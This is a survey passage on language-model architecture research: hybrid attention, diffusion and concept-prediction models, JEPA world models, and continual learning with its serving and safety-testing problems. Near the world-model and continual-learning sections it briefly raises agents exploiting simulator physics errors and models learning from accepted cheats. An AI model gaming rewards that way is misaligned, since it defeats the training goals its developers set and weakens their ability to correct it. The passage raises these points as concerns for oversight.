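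| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters when writing | 13 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

V4.1-Flash used less than half as much training compute as V4-Pro by the 6·N·D rule, yet it scored slightly higher on academic knowledge and programming. It recalled far fewer facts, even with 196 billion parameters of lookup tables, which suggests that a table of short phrases can't fully replace a larger network. Despite its much smaller store, it scored no lower than V4-Flash on long documents, though well below V4-Pro. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture, because V4.1-Flash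 also trained on more text, and DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better data.

Reducing compute can still lead to new abilities. When DeepSeek extended the text limit to a million tokens during reinforcement learning, V4.1-Flash kept improving on extremely long tasks. Training on such tasks would take far more compute with standard attention. A higher text limit doesn't always help, however. On the search test BrowseComp, K3 scored 90.4 with its full limit of a million tokens and 91.2 when the software condensed the text after 300,000, according to Kimi's model card.

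### From small tests to trillion-parameter models

Hybrid attention evidently works at the largest scale at which it has been publicly tested. Moonshot first tried Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, and nine months later used it in K3, which is 58 times larger. K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the gain from hybrid attention remains unknown because nobody has trained a version of K3 with full attention.

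Moonshot reports on its product site that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's (Kimi, 2026). That figure combines the effects of changes to attention, experts, connections between layers, training methods and data. In small experiments, Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model design, so architecture's share of the gain could be modest.

Gains from separate methods don't simply multiply, because the methods affect one another. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that, at about 60 billion parameters, tokens were spread less evenly across the experts in the first expert layer early in training with Muon than with AdamW. In some layers of Kimi K2, K3 and GLM-5, all trained with Muon, the balancing corrections overrode the router's top choice for most tokens. This rarely happened in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also trained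 with Muon, so the optimizer can't be the only cause. Small tests of one change at a time would miss such effects.

Mixture of experts is clearly in frontier use, since Google has said that Gemini 2.5 is built this way and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are too. Hybrid attention only just qualifies, because K3, which uses it, was close to the best models of July 2026. Sparse attention and Engram are in large released models near the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed how their current flagships handle long texts, how many parameters the models have or which optimizer trained them. The companies' low prices for rereading stored text fit several of these designs, but could also reflect better hardware or thinner margins.

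In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) expected the best models to remain transformers for at least a couple more years, with more and more changes to make them efficient. The open models of 2026 fit that forecast. Even K3, which uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers, produces text one token at a time.

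## Predicting something other than the next token: diffusion, concepts and world models

K3 writes one token at a time because it was trained to predict the next token, as nearly all large language models are. The prediction task determines what a network has to represent. Keeping track of a detail in the text lowers the loss only if that detail changes the odds of the next token. A network that must predict every pixel of a street video has to track each leaf on the trees, while one that predicts only where the cars will go can ignore the leaves.

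For text, next-token prediction leaves nothing out in principle. The probability of any passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) · p(token 2 | token 1) · p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) · …

A perfect next-token predictor would therefore be a perfect model of text. Training a model on a different task can still help if it lets the model learn more from limited data and compute, generate text faster, or learn from something other than text.

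### Diffusion: restoring damaged text

A diffusion language model learns to repair text that the training software has damaged. In masked diffusion, the most common version, a training step works like this:

1. The software picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token of a passage with probability t.
3. The network reads what is left, on both sides of every gap, and predicts the hidden tokens.
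4. The software measures the error on the hidden tokens and adjusts the weights.

loss = −(1/t) · Σ ln p(token i | visible tokens), summed over the hidden tokens

Dividing by t stops heavily masked passages from dominating the training.

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and predicts those again. If it keeps 20 tokens per pass, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 50 passes through the network, instead of the 1,000 needed to generate one token at a time.

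However, tokens chosen in the same pass can't depend on each other. If two blanks could equally well be "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", a model that fills each blank separately will write "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" half the time. More passes reduce such clashes but take longer.

Two systems drew attention to diffusion in 2025. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, matched Meta's Llama 3 8B and beat GPT-4o at recalling text in reverse order, according to Dubach. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens per second.

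However, a widely cited study by Shen Nie and colleagues found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this figure.

| Method | Compute needed, relative to next-token prediction |
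|---|---|
| Similar to the earlier study | 17.8 times |
| Same models, scored in the order in which they fill the blanks | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, with separate layers for finished and masked text | 7.8 times |
| The same with blocks of 8 | 4.6 times |
| The same with blocks of 4 | 3.0 times |

A block model writes its blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only inside each one. A block of one token would be ordinary next-token prediction, so smaller blocks save compute partly by making the model less like a diffusion model. With blocks of four, a model can write at most four tokens per pass. The runs also used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than a frontier run.

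Developers can avoid most of the extra cost by converting a finished ordinary model into a diffusion model. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLaDA2.0* with models of 16 and 100 billion parameters. They raised the block size in stages from 1 token to 4,096, trained at that size, and then reduced it to a small size such as 32. They note that diffusion models trained from scratch had mostly stayed at or below 8 billion parameters and still lagged behind the best ordinary models.

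### Learning from repeated text

The extra compute might be justified if diffusion models learned more from scarce text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) pointed out that earlier comparisons had trained each model on its text only once. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion total tokens, varying how many were unique. The ordinary models did better when there was plenty of unique text, but the diffusion models overtook them when there was very little. A diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens roughly matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion.

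A likely reason is that masking turns one text into many different training examples. A passage of 1,000 tokens can be masked in 2^1000 ways, whereas in next-token prediction the model makes the same 1,000 predictions on every pass.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested whether this benefit requires diffusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests.

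| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8% |
| Next-token prediction with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token prediction with five times the usual weight decay | 50.0% |
| Next-token prediction with dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout switches off a random share of the values inside a network at each training step. Gao's study switched off a tenth of them in one part of each layer. Hiding input tokens gave an ordinary model almost all the benefit of diffusion, and dropout gave it more. Ni and colleagues had also added noise to ordinary models, which narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the two studies conflict. Xu and colleagues found that strong weight decay removes most of diffusion's advantage, which supports Gao's result. A developer short of text should therefore try dropout and weight decay first, since neither multiplies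 the compute needed for training.

### How far diffusion has come in 2026

Google released an open diffusion model on June 10, 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, presented it mainly as a faster way to generate text. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains how Google DeepMind converted it from Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. The conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training.

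DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens instead of blanks, so it can still replace a token that it accepted earlier. It stops when its predictions are confident and no longer changing, which takes about 12 passes on average. The gain in speed is:

speedup = tokens per pass / slowdown of each pass = 19.7 / 2.77 = 7.1

Processing 256 tokens takes only 2.77 times as long as processing one because, with a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, leaving much of its computing capacity idle. An ordinary model can also use that capacity by answering many users at once. With about 32 or more simultaneous users, ordinary Gemma 4 produces more tokens in total than the diffusion version. Diffusion is therefore better suited to people who run a model for themselves or will pay extra for speed than to a mass-market service.

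The table compares the two with LLaDA2.1 Flash and Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs. The speeds come from different hardware.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in parallel | LLaDA2.1 Flash | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 88.3% | 84.2% | 69.1% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3% | 79.8% | 73.2% | 68.7% | 75.2% |
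| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% | 39.4% | 79.4% |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 | 375 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, so the drop in its scores from the conversion can be measured separately from the drop from parallel writing. In mathematics, the conversion lowered the score by about 4 points and parallel writing lowered it by another 15. In programming, the conversion caused most of the drop. The final training stage also taught the model to write shorter answers, so it misses some of the benefit of long reasoning.

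Seeing a whole block at once helps with some tasks. In one example, the prompt asked for the answer to a calculation first and the working afterwards. Gemma 4 wrote −1 and had to correct itself at the end. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to the correct −25 as it developed the working below. Ordinary models can easily avoid this problem by reasoning before they answer.

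*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that masked diffusion models already serve production workloads, but no developer has disclosed a frontier model that generates text this way. Diffusion is therefore a commercial method for generating text quickly, but as a route to more capable models it has been shown only at small scale. Ordinary models can largely copy its best-supported advantage in capability.

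### Predicting a chunk of meaning

A model can predict a vector that represents the next few words or the whole next sentence, instead of predicting the next token. Meta's 2024 Large Concept Model predicts a vector for the next sentence in a fixed space that another network defines, then turns that vector into words.

The model in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) learns its own sentence vectors. It compresses each finished sentence into one vector, which it uses when writing later sentences. The only training signal is the error on later tokens. GPT-2 needed 5 to 8% more data to match it, but the models had at most about 85 million parameters and trained on no more than 50 million tokens.

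The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes the largest test so far. NCP stands for next concept prediction, and a "concept" here is the average of the vectors for four consecutive tokens. The team split the 32 layers of the open model Olmo 3 7B into halves and put an eight-layer Concept Module between them. The first half processes the tokens, the module predicts the concept for the next four tokens, and the second half uses that prediction while generating those tokens.

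The model doesn't predict the concept vector freely. It divides the vector into 32 segments and has a codebook of 128 learned vectors e for each segment. The module assigns a probability π to every entry and takes the weighted average:

predicted segment = Σ π(n)·e(n), summed over the 128 entries

With 32 segments, the codebooks can represent 128^32 combinations, or about 10^67, while storing only 4,096 short vectors. The full training loss adds two terms to the usual one:

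loss = token loss + α·(distance from predicted to actual concept) + β·(distance from actual concept to nearest codebook entries)

The finished model has 8.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It matched the final loss of Olmo 3 7B after 51.3% of those tokens, and its own final loss was 0.091 lower. On 30 groups of tests, it averaged 49.0, compared with 46.6 for Olmo.

Much of that advantage probably comes from other changes. The new model has about 25% more parameters. An ordinary Olmo with the same number of parameters had slightly lower loss than the concept model over the first 200 billion tokens, although it used about 18% more compute. The team also added new connections between layers and used the Muon optimizer for most of the weights, whereas the original Olmo was trained with AdamW. When the team added the parts one at a time, the Concept Module, the connections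 and the concept loss each helped. The team estimates from its scaling curves that the model with all these changes has 1.74 times the compute efficiency of Olmo, but this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of concept prediction.

The concept model's average lead also fell from 2.45 points to 0.59 after a second stage of training on more carefully chosen text, and the model did slightly worse than Olmo in programming. The evidence for concept prediction is therefore a modest gain at small scale, which may not persist after post-training.

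### When a good prediction is worthless

A model can predict vectors accurately and still learn nothing useful. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) describes two ways this kind of training can fail.

The first is collapse, in which the network gives every passage the same vector. It can then predict the next vector with zero error, but the vector contains no information about the text, so the best it can do with tokens is guess them according to how common they are overall.

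The second is drift. Part of a vector may have no effect on the next token, so a model can predict tokens perfectly and still be slightly wrong about that part. When it runs for several steps on its own predicted vectors, the errors accumulate. In a simple case, each step multiplies the vector by a and adds unpredictable noise of variance s², which gives an expected squared error after H steps of:

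error = s²·(1 − a^(2H)) / (1 − a²)

With a = 0.9 and s² = 1, the error grows from 1 after one step to 4.3 after eight, and levels off near 5.3. With a = 1, it reaches 8 after eight steps and keeps growing. The token loss doesn't capture this growth because it measures only predictions one step ahead from real text. The same problem could affect latent reasoning that feeds vectors back into the network.

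Hong's results are theorems, so they don't show how often trained models fail this way. NCP-ArchPreview keeps the ordinary token loss, which protects it from complete collapse. Drift is a greater risk, because its Concept Module trains on actual concepts but receives its own predictions when the model generates text. Its good scores on worked mathematics problems suggest that the errors stay manageable over a full answer.

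### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. An agent with a world model can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for this in 2022 called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). The training software hides part of a video. An encoder E turns the visible part x into vectors, and a predictor P uses them to guess the vectors of the hidden part y. In simplified form:

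loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖²

E′ is a second encoder that computes the target. Because the network never has to reproduce pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf will move.

This freedom also makes collapse the main danger. Unlike the concept model, JEPA has no token loss to keep its vectors informative, so an encoder that returns a constant would achieve a perfect score. Meta's video models guard against this by making E′ a copy of E that follows it slowly, and by holding the target fixed during each adjustment of the weights. The encoder then can't lower the loss just by moving the target towards the prediction. Another guard is a penalty on vectors z that don't vary enough:

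penalty = ‖Cov(z) − I‖²

Cov(z) is the covariance matrix, which measures how the vector's numbers vary across examples, and I is the identity matrix. A vector that is the same for every example has a covariance of zero, so its penalty equals the number of dimensions.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 this way in 2025 on more than a million hours of internet video. It then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that also takes a robot's actions into account. To plan a movement, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the outcomes of many possible action sequences, and chooses the one that comes closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first action, then the system plans again. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in laboratories new to the system. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions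 it isn't enough* notes that such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

Generative simulators predict the picture itself. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Such a simulator could give agents endless places to practise. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, so an agent could learn to rely on mistakes in its physics. Companies already use world models to train self-driving cars. No developer has disclosed that a frontier language model learned its skills in one, so for language models this use also remains at small scale.

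### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun thinks language models are useful and accepts that they are getting very good at writing code, but says "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He argues that they lack lasting memory and grounding in the physical world, and that intelligence begins with action rather than words.

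LeCun's best-known argument is that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He made it at a conference in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In recent talks, he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes of visual information per second, or 1.2 × 10^14 bytes in total. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens come to about the same amount at four bytes each. The comparison counts raw bytes, and most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier. It still shows that text is not the only large source of data, which matters more as text runs short.

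Reasoning models routinely solve problems with very long chains of thought because they detect mistakes and go back to correct them. This contradicts LeCun's earlier argument that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length because every token might take it off course. His argument would hold only if errors could never be corrected.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build the alternative. The company has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product within months. LeCun hopes eventually to build a "universal world model" as the basis for general intelligence, but this is only a proposal, and he has given no date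 for even a first model.

Language models have done much that is hard to reconcile with LeCun's pessimism. In 2026, OpenAI's models answered long-standing questions in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. To plan in those games, it must have had some way to predict what its moves would do. LeCun can fairly reply that games on a screen are much simpler than a kitchen, and that today's systems go beyond scaled-up text prediction because they also use images, reinforcement learning and tools. But developers added all of these to language models without replacing them, which weakens the case for starting over.

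The best recent evidence for LeCun's view concerns vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. This fits the idea that models trained mainly on language have a weaker grasp of what they see.

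But the weakness is small in absolute terms. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had built the exam from questions that some model had got wrong. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants. That shortfall is more serious for a robot that must be right every time. The exam also can't show that JEPA would do better than a language model with more visual training.

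The two approaches can also be combined. Meta connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and the combined model got some of the best scores at the time for its size on questions about videos. Learning to predict in an abstract space may therefore end up as a way to improve language models' visual understanding.

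## Learning after deployment

A language model stops learning when its training ends. Developers freeze the weights before release, so a correction a user makes today doesn't affect tomorrow's answers. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A model has only what it learned in training and what is in its context, the text it can currently read.

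Continual learning, which means lasting learning from new experience without losing older abilities, would fill that gap. Developers have two reasons to freeze the weights instead. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed its weights. Training on new material also tends to erase what a network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

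### How one lesson damages another

Take a network with only two weights, which answers w1·x1 + w2·x2. Both weights start at 1. An old task has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2, which the network gives. A new task has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 3, but the network answers 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input it multiplied:

new w = w + η·(correct answer − given answer)·x

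With a learning rate η of 1, the first weight rises to 3 and the second stays at 1. The network now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. The size of the damage is:

change in old answer = η·(error on new task)·(old x · new x) = 1·2·1 = 2

The last factor measures how much the two tasks rely on the same weights. If it were zero, learning the new task would not worsen performance on the old one.

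Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on the two together would produce them. Developers apply this idea by mixing old data into new training, which is called replay. But the amount of old data to replay grows as the model learns more. Another common workaround, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. These matrices still affect the model's answers to old questions, so LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

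### Updating a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to store new knowledge in weights that old knowledge hardly uses. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, a memory layer with a million slots replaced part of one ordinary layer. Each token read 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. Memory layers normally stay fixed after training, but these slots could change.

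Training every slot that a new text used still caused forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot i:

score(i) = (share of the new text's reads that go to slot i) · ln((B + 1)/(b(i) + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b(i) is the number of those batches that used slot i. A slot that gets 5% of the reads but appears in every ordinary batch scores zero, while one that gets 2% of the reads and appears in ten ordinary batches scores 0.09. The software then trained only the 500 slots with the highest scores, about 0.05% of the memory.

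The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when the team trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. The sparse method used a different optimizer from the others, but it still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

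*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models that had already finished pretraining and again found little forgetting, so a developer might not have to build a new model to use the method. But the evidence so far is for facts in small models. A fact may fit into a few slots, but a skill such as judging what a client will like probably draws on weights the model uses for almost everything.

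### Weights that change while the model reads

In test-time training, a model goes on training on whatever text it is reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea with a network that has no attention and so sees only the latest token. After each token, the software takes an ordinary training step:

new W = W − η·(gradient of the loss on the latest token)

Suppose a novel contains the name "Captain Orlov", and after "Captain" the network gave "Orlov" a 20% chance and another name 80%. If the gradient step acts directly on the two scores with a learning rate of 1, the chance of "Orlov" rises to 55% the next time "Captain" appears, without the network storing any earlier text.

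Kimi K3, a large model near the frontier, already learns as it reads in a narrow sense. Its linear attention uses the delta rule to update a fixed-size memory. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the memory returns and the new value, with β as the learning rate.

*Titans* (2025), from Google, uses a small neural network as its memory instead of a matrix. The memory changes more when a passage produces a larger gradient, which the researchers call surprise. Attention handles recent text, and a set of fixed parameters holds knowledge about the task. The design can process contexts of more than 2 million tokens.

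Google released no code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt the model for *Titans Revisited* (2025). When it predicted which film a user would watch next, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, about level with a standard model's 0.45. They then trained only the memory on new articles and kept the rest of the model frozen. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. The frozen parts may have encoded text in a way that no longer suited the changed memory. The model was small and read text in short pieces, so a larger one might do better.

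These memories are also usually temporary. *ATLAS* (2025) uses the term "test time memorization" because what the model learns typically doesn't carry over after the memory resets for a new text. This kind of test-time training is therefore closer to a compact form of context than to continual learning.

Behrouz and colleagues try to add intermediate levels between a memory that changes with every token and weights that never change. Their model, Hope, contains a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, for instance one every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. If a fast block overwrites some information, a slower one may still hold it and help restore it.

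To test this, the team adapted Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and had a model learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model translated far worse after learning both than after learning either alone. After learning both, Hope with three extra memory levels translated each language almost as well as the ordinary model had after learning only that one. But the models learned both languages within their context, so the test doesn't show that Hope would retain them months later.

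The team also trained versions of Hope from scratch. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on language and reasoning tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans. The blocks with different speeds can't explain most of the lead over the transformer, since removing them lowered reasoning accuracy by less than one point. But Hope was much worse than the transformer at retrieving exact details. When several similar entries were hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, Hope found the right one 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the transformer. A version of Hope that kept full attention scored 60.8%. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved forgetting, because a network of limited size has to discard something to make room.

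### Models that write their own lessons

Choosing the right weights to change is only part of the problem, because a single passage is often poor training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on encyclopedia passages and then asked questions without showing it the text. Training on the passage itself hardly helped. Their method, SEAL, teaches the model to write better lessons:

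1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative lists of its implications.
2. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The software trains the original model to write more lists like the one that produced the best copy.

| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
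|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In the last column, the model trained on all 200 passages together. When it trained on passages one at a time, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Testing a list took 30 to 45 seconds because the software had to train and test a whole model to calculate one reward. The method also needs questions with known answers, which most documents don't include.

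Synapse, a system from Georgia Tech, trains a model on practice articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers written by another model. According to Inc. Russia, an updated Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions about invented future events correctly, compared with 63.3% for one of the best alternatives. But updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking those up in a database worked better. Weight updates and lookup may therefore suit different kinds of knowledge.

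In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model could test its edits and withdrew them in five of eight sessions. Three smaller models made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether gains can build on one another, which continual learning requires.

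### Keeping a network able to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can lose the ability to learn anything new, even when forgetting earlier tasks is acceptable. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). After a long series of tasks, standard networks learned little better than shallow ones, and many of their units had become inactive or too similar to one another. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If its weights change so that this happens for every input, its gradient is also zero, and ordinary training can't reactivate it.

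Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random weights. Networks trained this way stayed able to learn, apparently indefinitely. The problem may not appear with only a few tasks, so a developer that updates a model a handful of times might never encounter it.

Sutton and Khurram Javed's company, Oak Lab, wants to build agents that keep updating, because its founders regard any model of the world as only an approximation. Their target, which is still only a proposal, is a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they tested a network's ability to learn new tasks, not how well it remembered old ones.

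### Long context and notes

Frontier systems currently work around frozen weights by giving the model more text as input. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (August 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software collects many text files and puts the ones that seem relevant into the model's context. The selection can be clumsy. For example, Claude's memory might connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

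GPT-6 Astra's notes and search in Codex are a more developed version. They can preserve details that repeated summaries might drop, such as why a fix failed. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

A larger context could reduce the need for notes. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* considers whether those six months of experience could fit in the context. Someone reading 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute would take in about 20 million tokens over six months. Those tokens would take up 18 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's long-term store and about 560 gigabytes in Kimi K3's growing memory. Storing six months of text is therefore feasible, though video would take far more space.

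Using such a long text well is harder. On a test of finding one of several similar items in a conversation of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. Twenty million tokens is at least 20 times as long as those conversations. Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that performance may degrade when developers train a model on shorter contexts than the ones they serve.

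### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The best evidence that a model can learn a great deal without changing its weights comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Players have to work out each game's rules and goal by experimenting, and the games exclude language and outside knowledge, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scoring squares the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the player's, so a player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

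When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. Astra's near-perfect score depended on keeping its earlier reasoning, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how large the difference was at several levels of reasoning effort:

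| Reasoning effort | Astra keeps only notes it chose to write | Astra keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so learning inside the context was enough for these games. But the first column shows that Astra's notes did not preserve much of what it had worked out, even though it had invented a compact notation.

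Patel makes the same complaint about notes in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom practises once and leaves written advice for the next. The comparison overstates the problem, since a language model starts with far more relevant skill than these students, but Astra's results show that the loss from relying on notes can still be large.

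ARC-AGI-3 is also a test of fast learning. Human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, roughly ten minutes each. A model keeps its notes and reasoning for only one game, so it never has to use something it learned weeks earlier or combine lessons from a hundred jobs. Each game has fixed rules and predictable outcomes. ARC Prize cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

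### Serving and testing a model that changes

Even a reliable method of continual learning would be awkward to deploy if each user needed a private copy of the model. A million copies of Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 million terabytes of storage. Data centres would also lose the efficiency of answering many users at once with the same weights.

Small additions to a shared model avoid most of this cost. A LoRA adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini this way. Some frontier models are therefore already used with customised weights, but the customer trains the adapter on chosen examples and it stays fixed after that. Transformer notes that the method works for small updates but not for large new skills. The sparse method would also need little storage, since updating 500 slots changes only about a megabyte of numbers.

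A developer could instead update one set of weights with what the model learns from all users. Each user would benefit from what the model learned from the others, but the model might repeat one company's secrets to another, and a single malicious user could change the model for everyone.

Safety testing is harder still, because a test covers only the weights that existed when someone ran it. One shared model updated nightly would produce 365 versions a year, and a million separately updated models would produce 365 million. Automatic tests could check each version and restore the previous one if something went wrong, but they would miss failures nobody had thought to test for. Notes are easier to correct because people can read them and delete a bad one, whereas a model that learned from an accepted cheat by changing its weights would have no single entry to remove.

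Fan, Liu and colleagues want a person to approve every model that has modified itself. That would be possible for occasional updates but not for millions of personal ones. Patel argues that locking in safety regulation now would be a mistake. Rules that covered only the original release would miss later changes, but legislators could also require new tests after substantial updates.

### The dispute over continual learning

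In a June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argued that large companies were slow to use language models because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were too cautious. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that November and said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

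Amodei was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert doubted that it needed a special solution, and expected ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz made a similar but more practical argument in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel had complained that a model learned his writing style during a session and then lost it, and Mowshowitz suggested starting each session with a few good examples.

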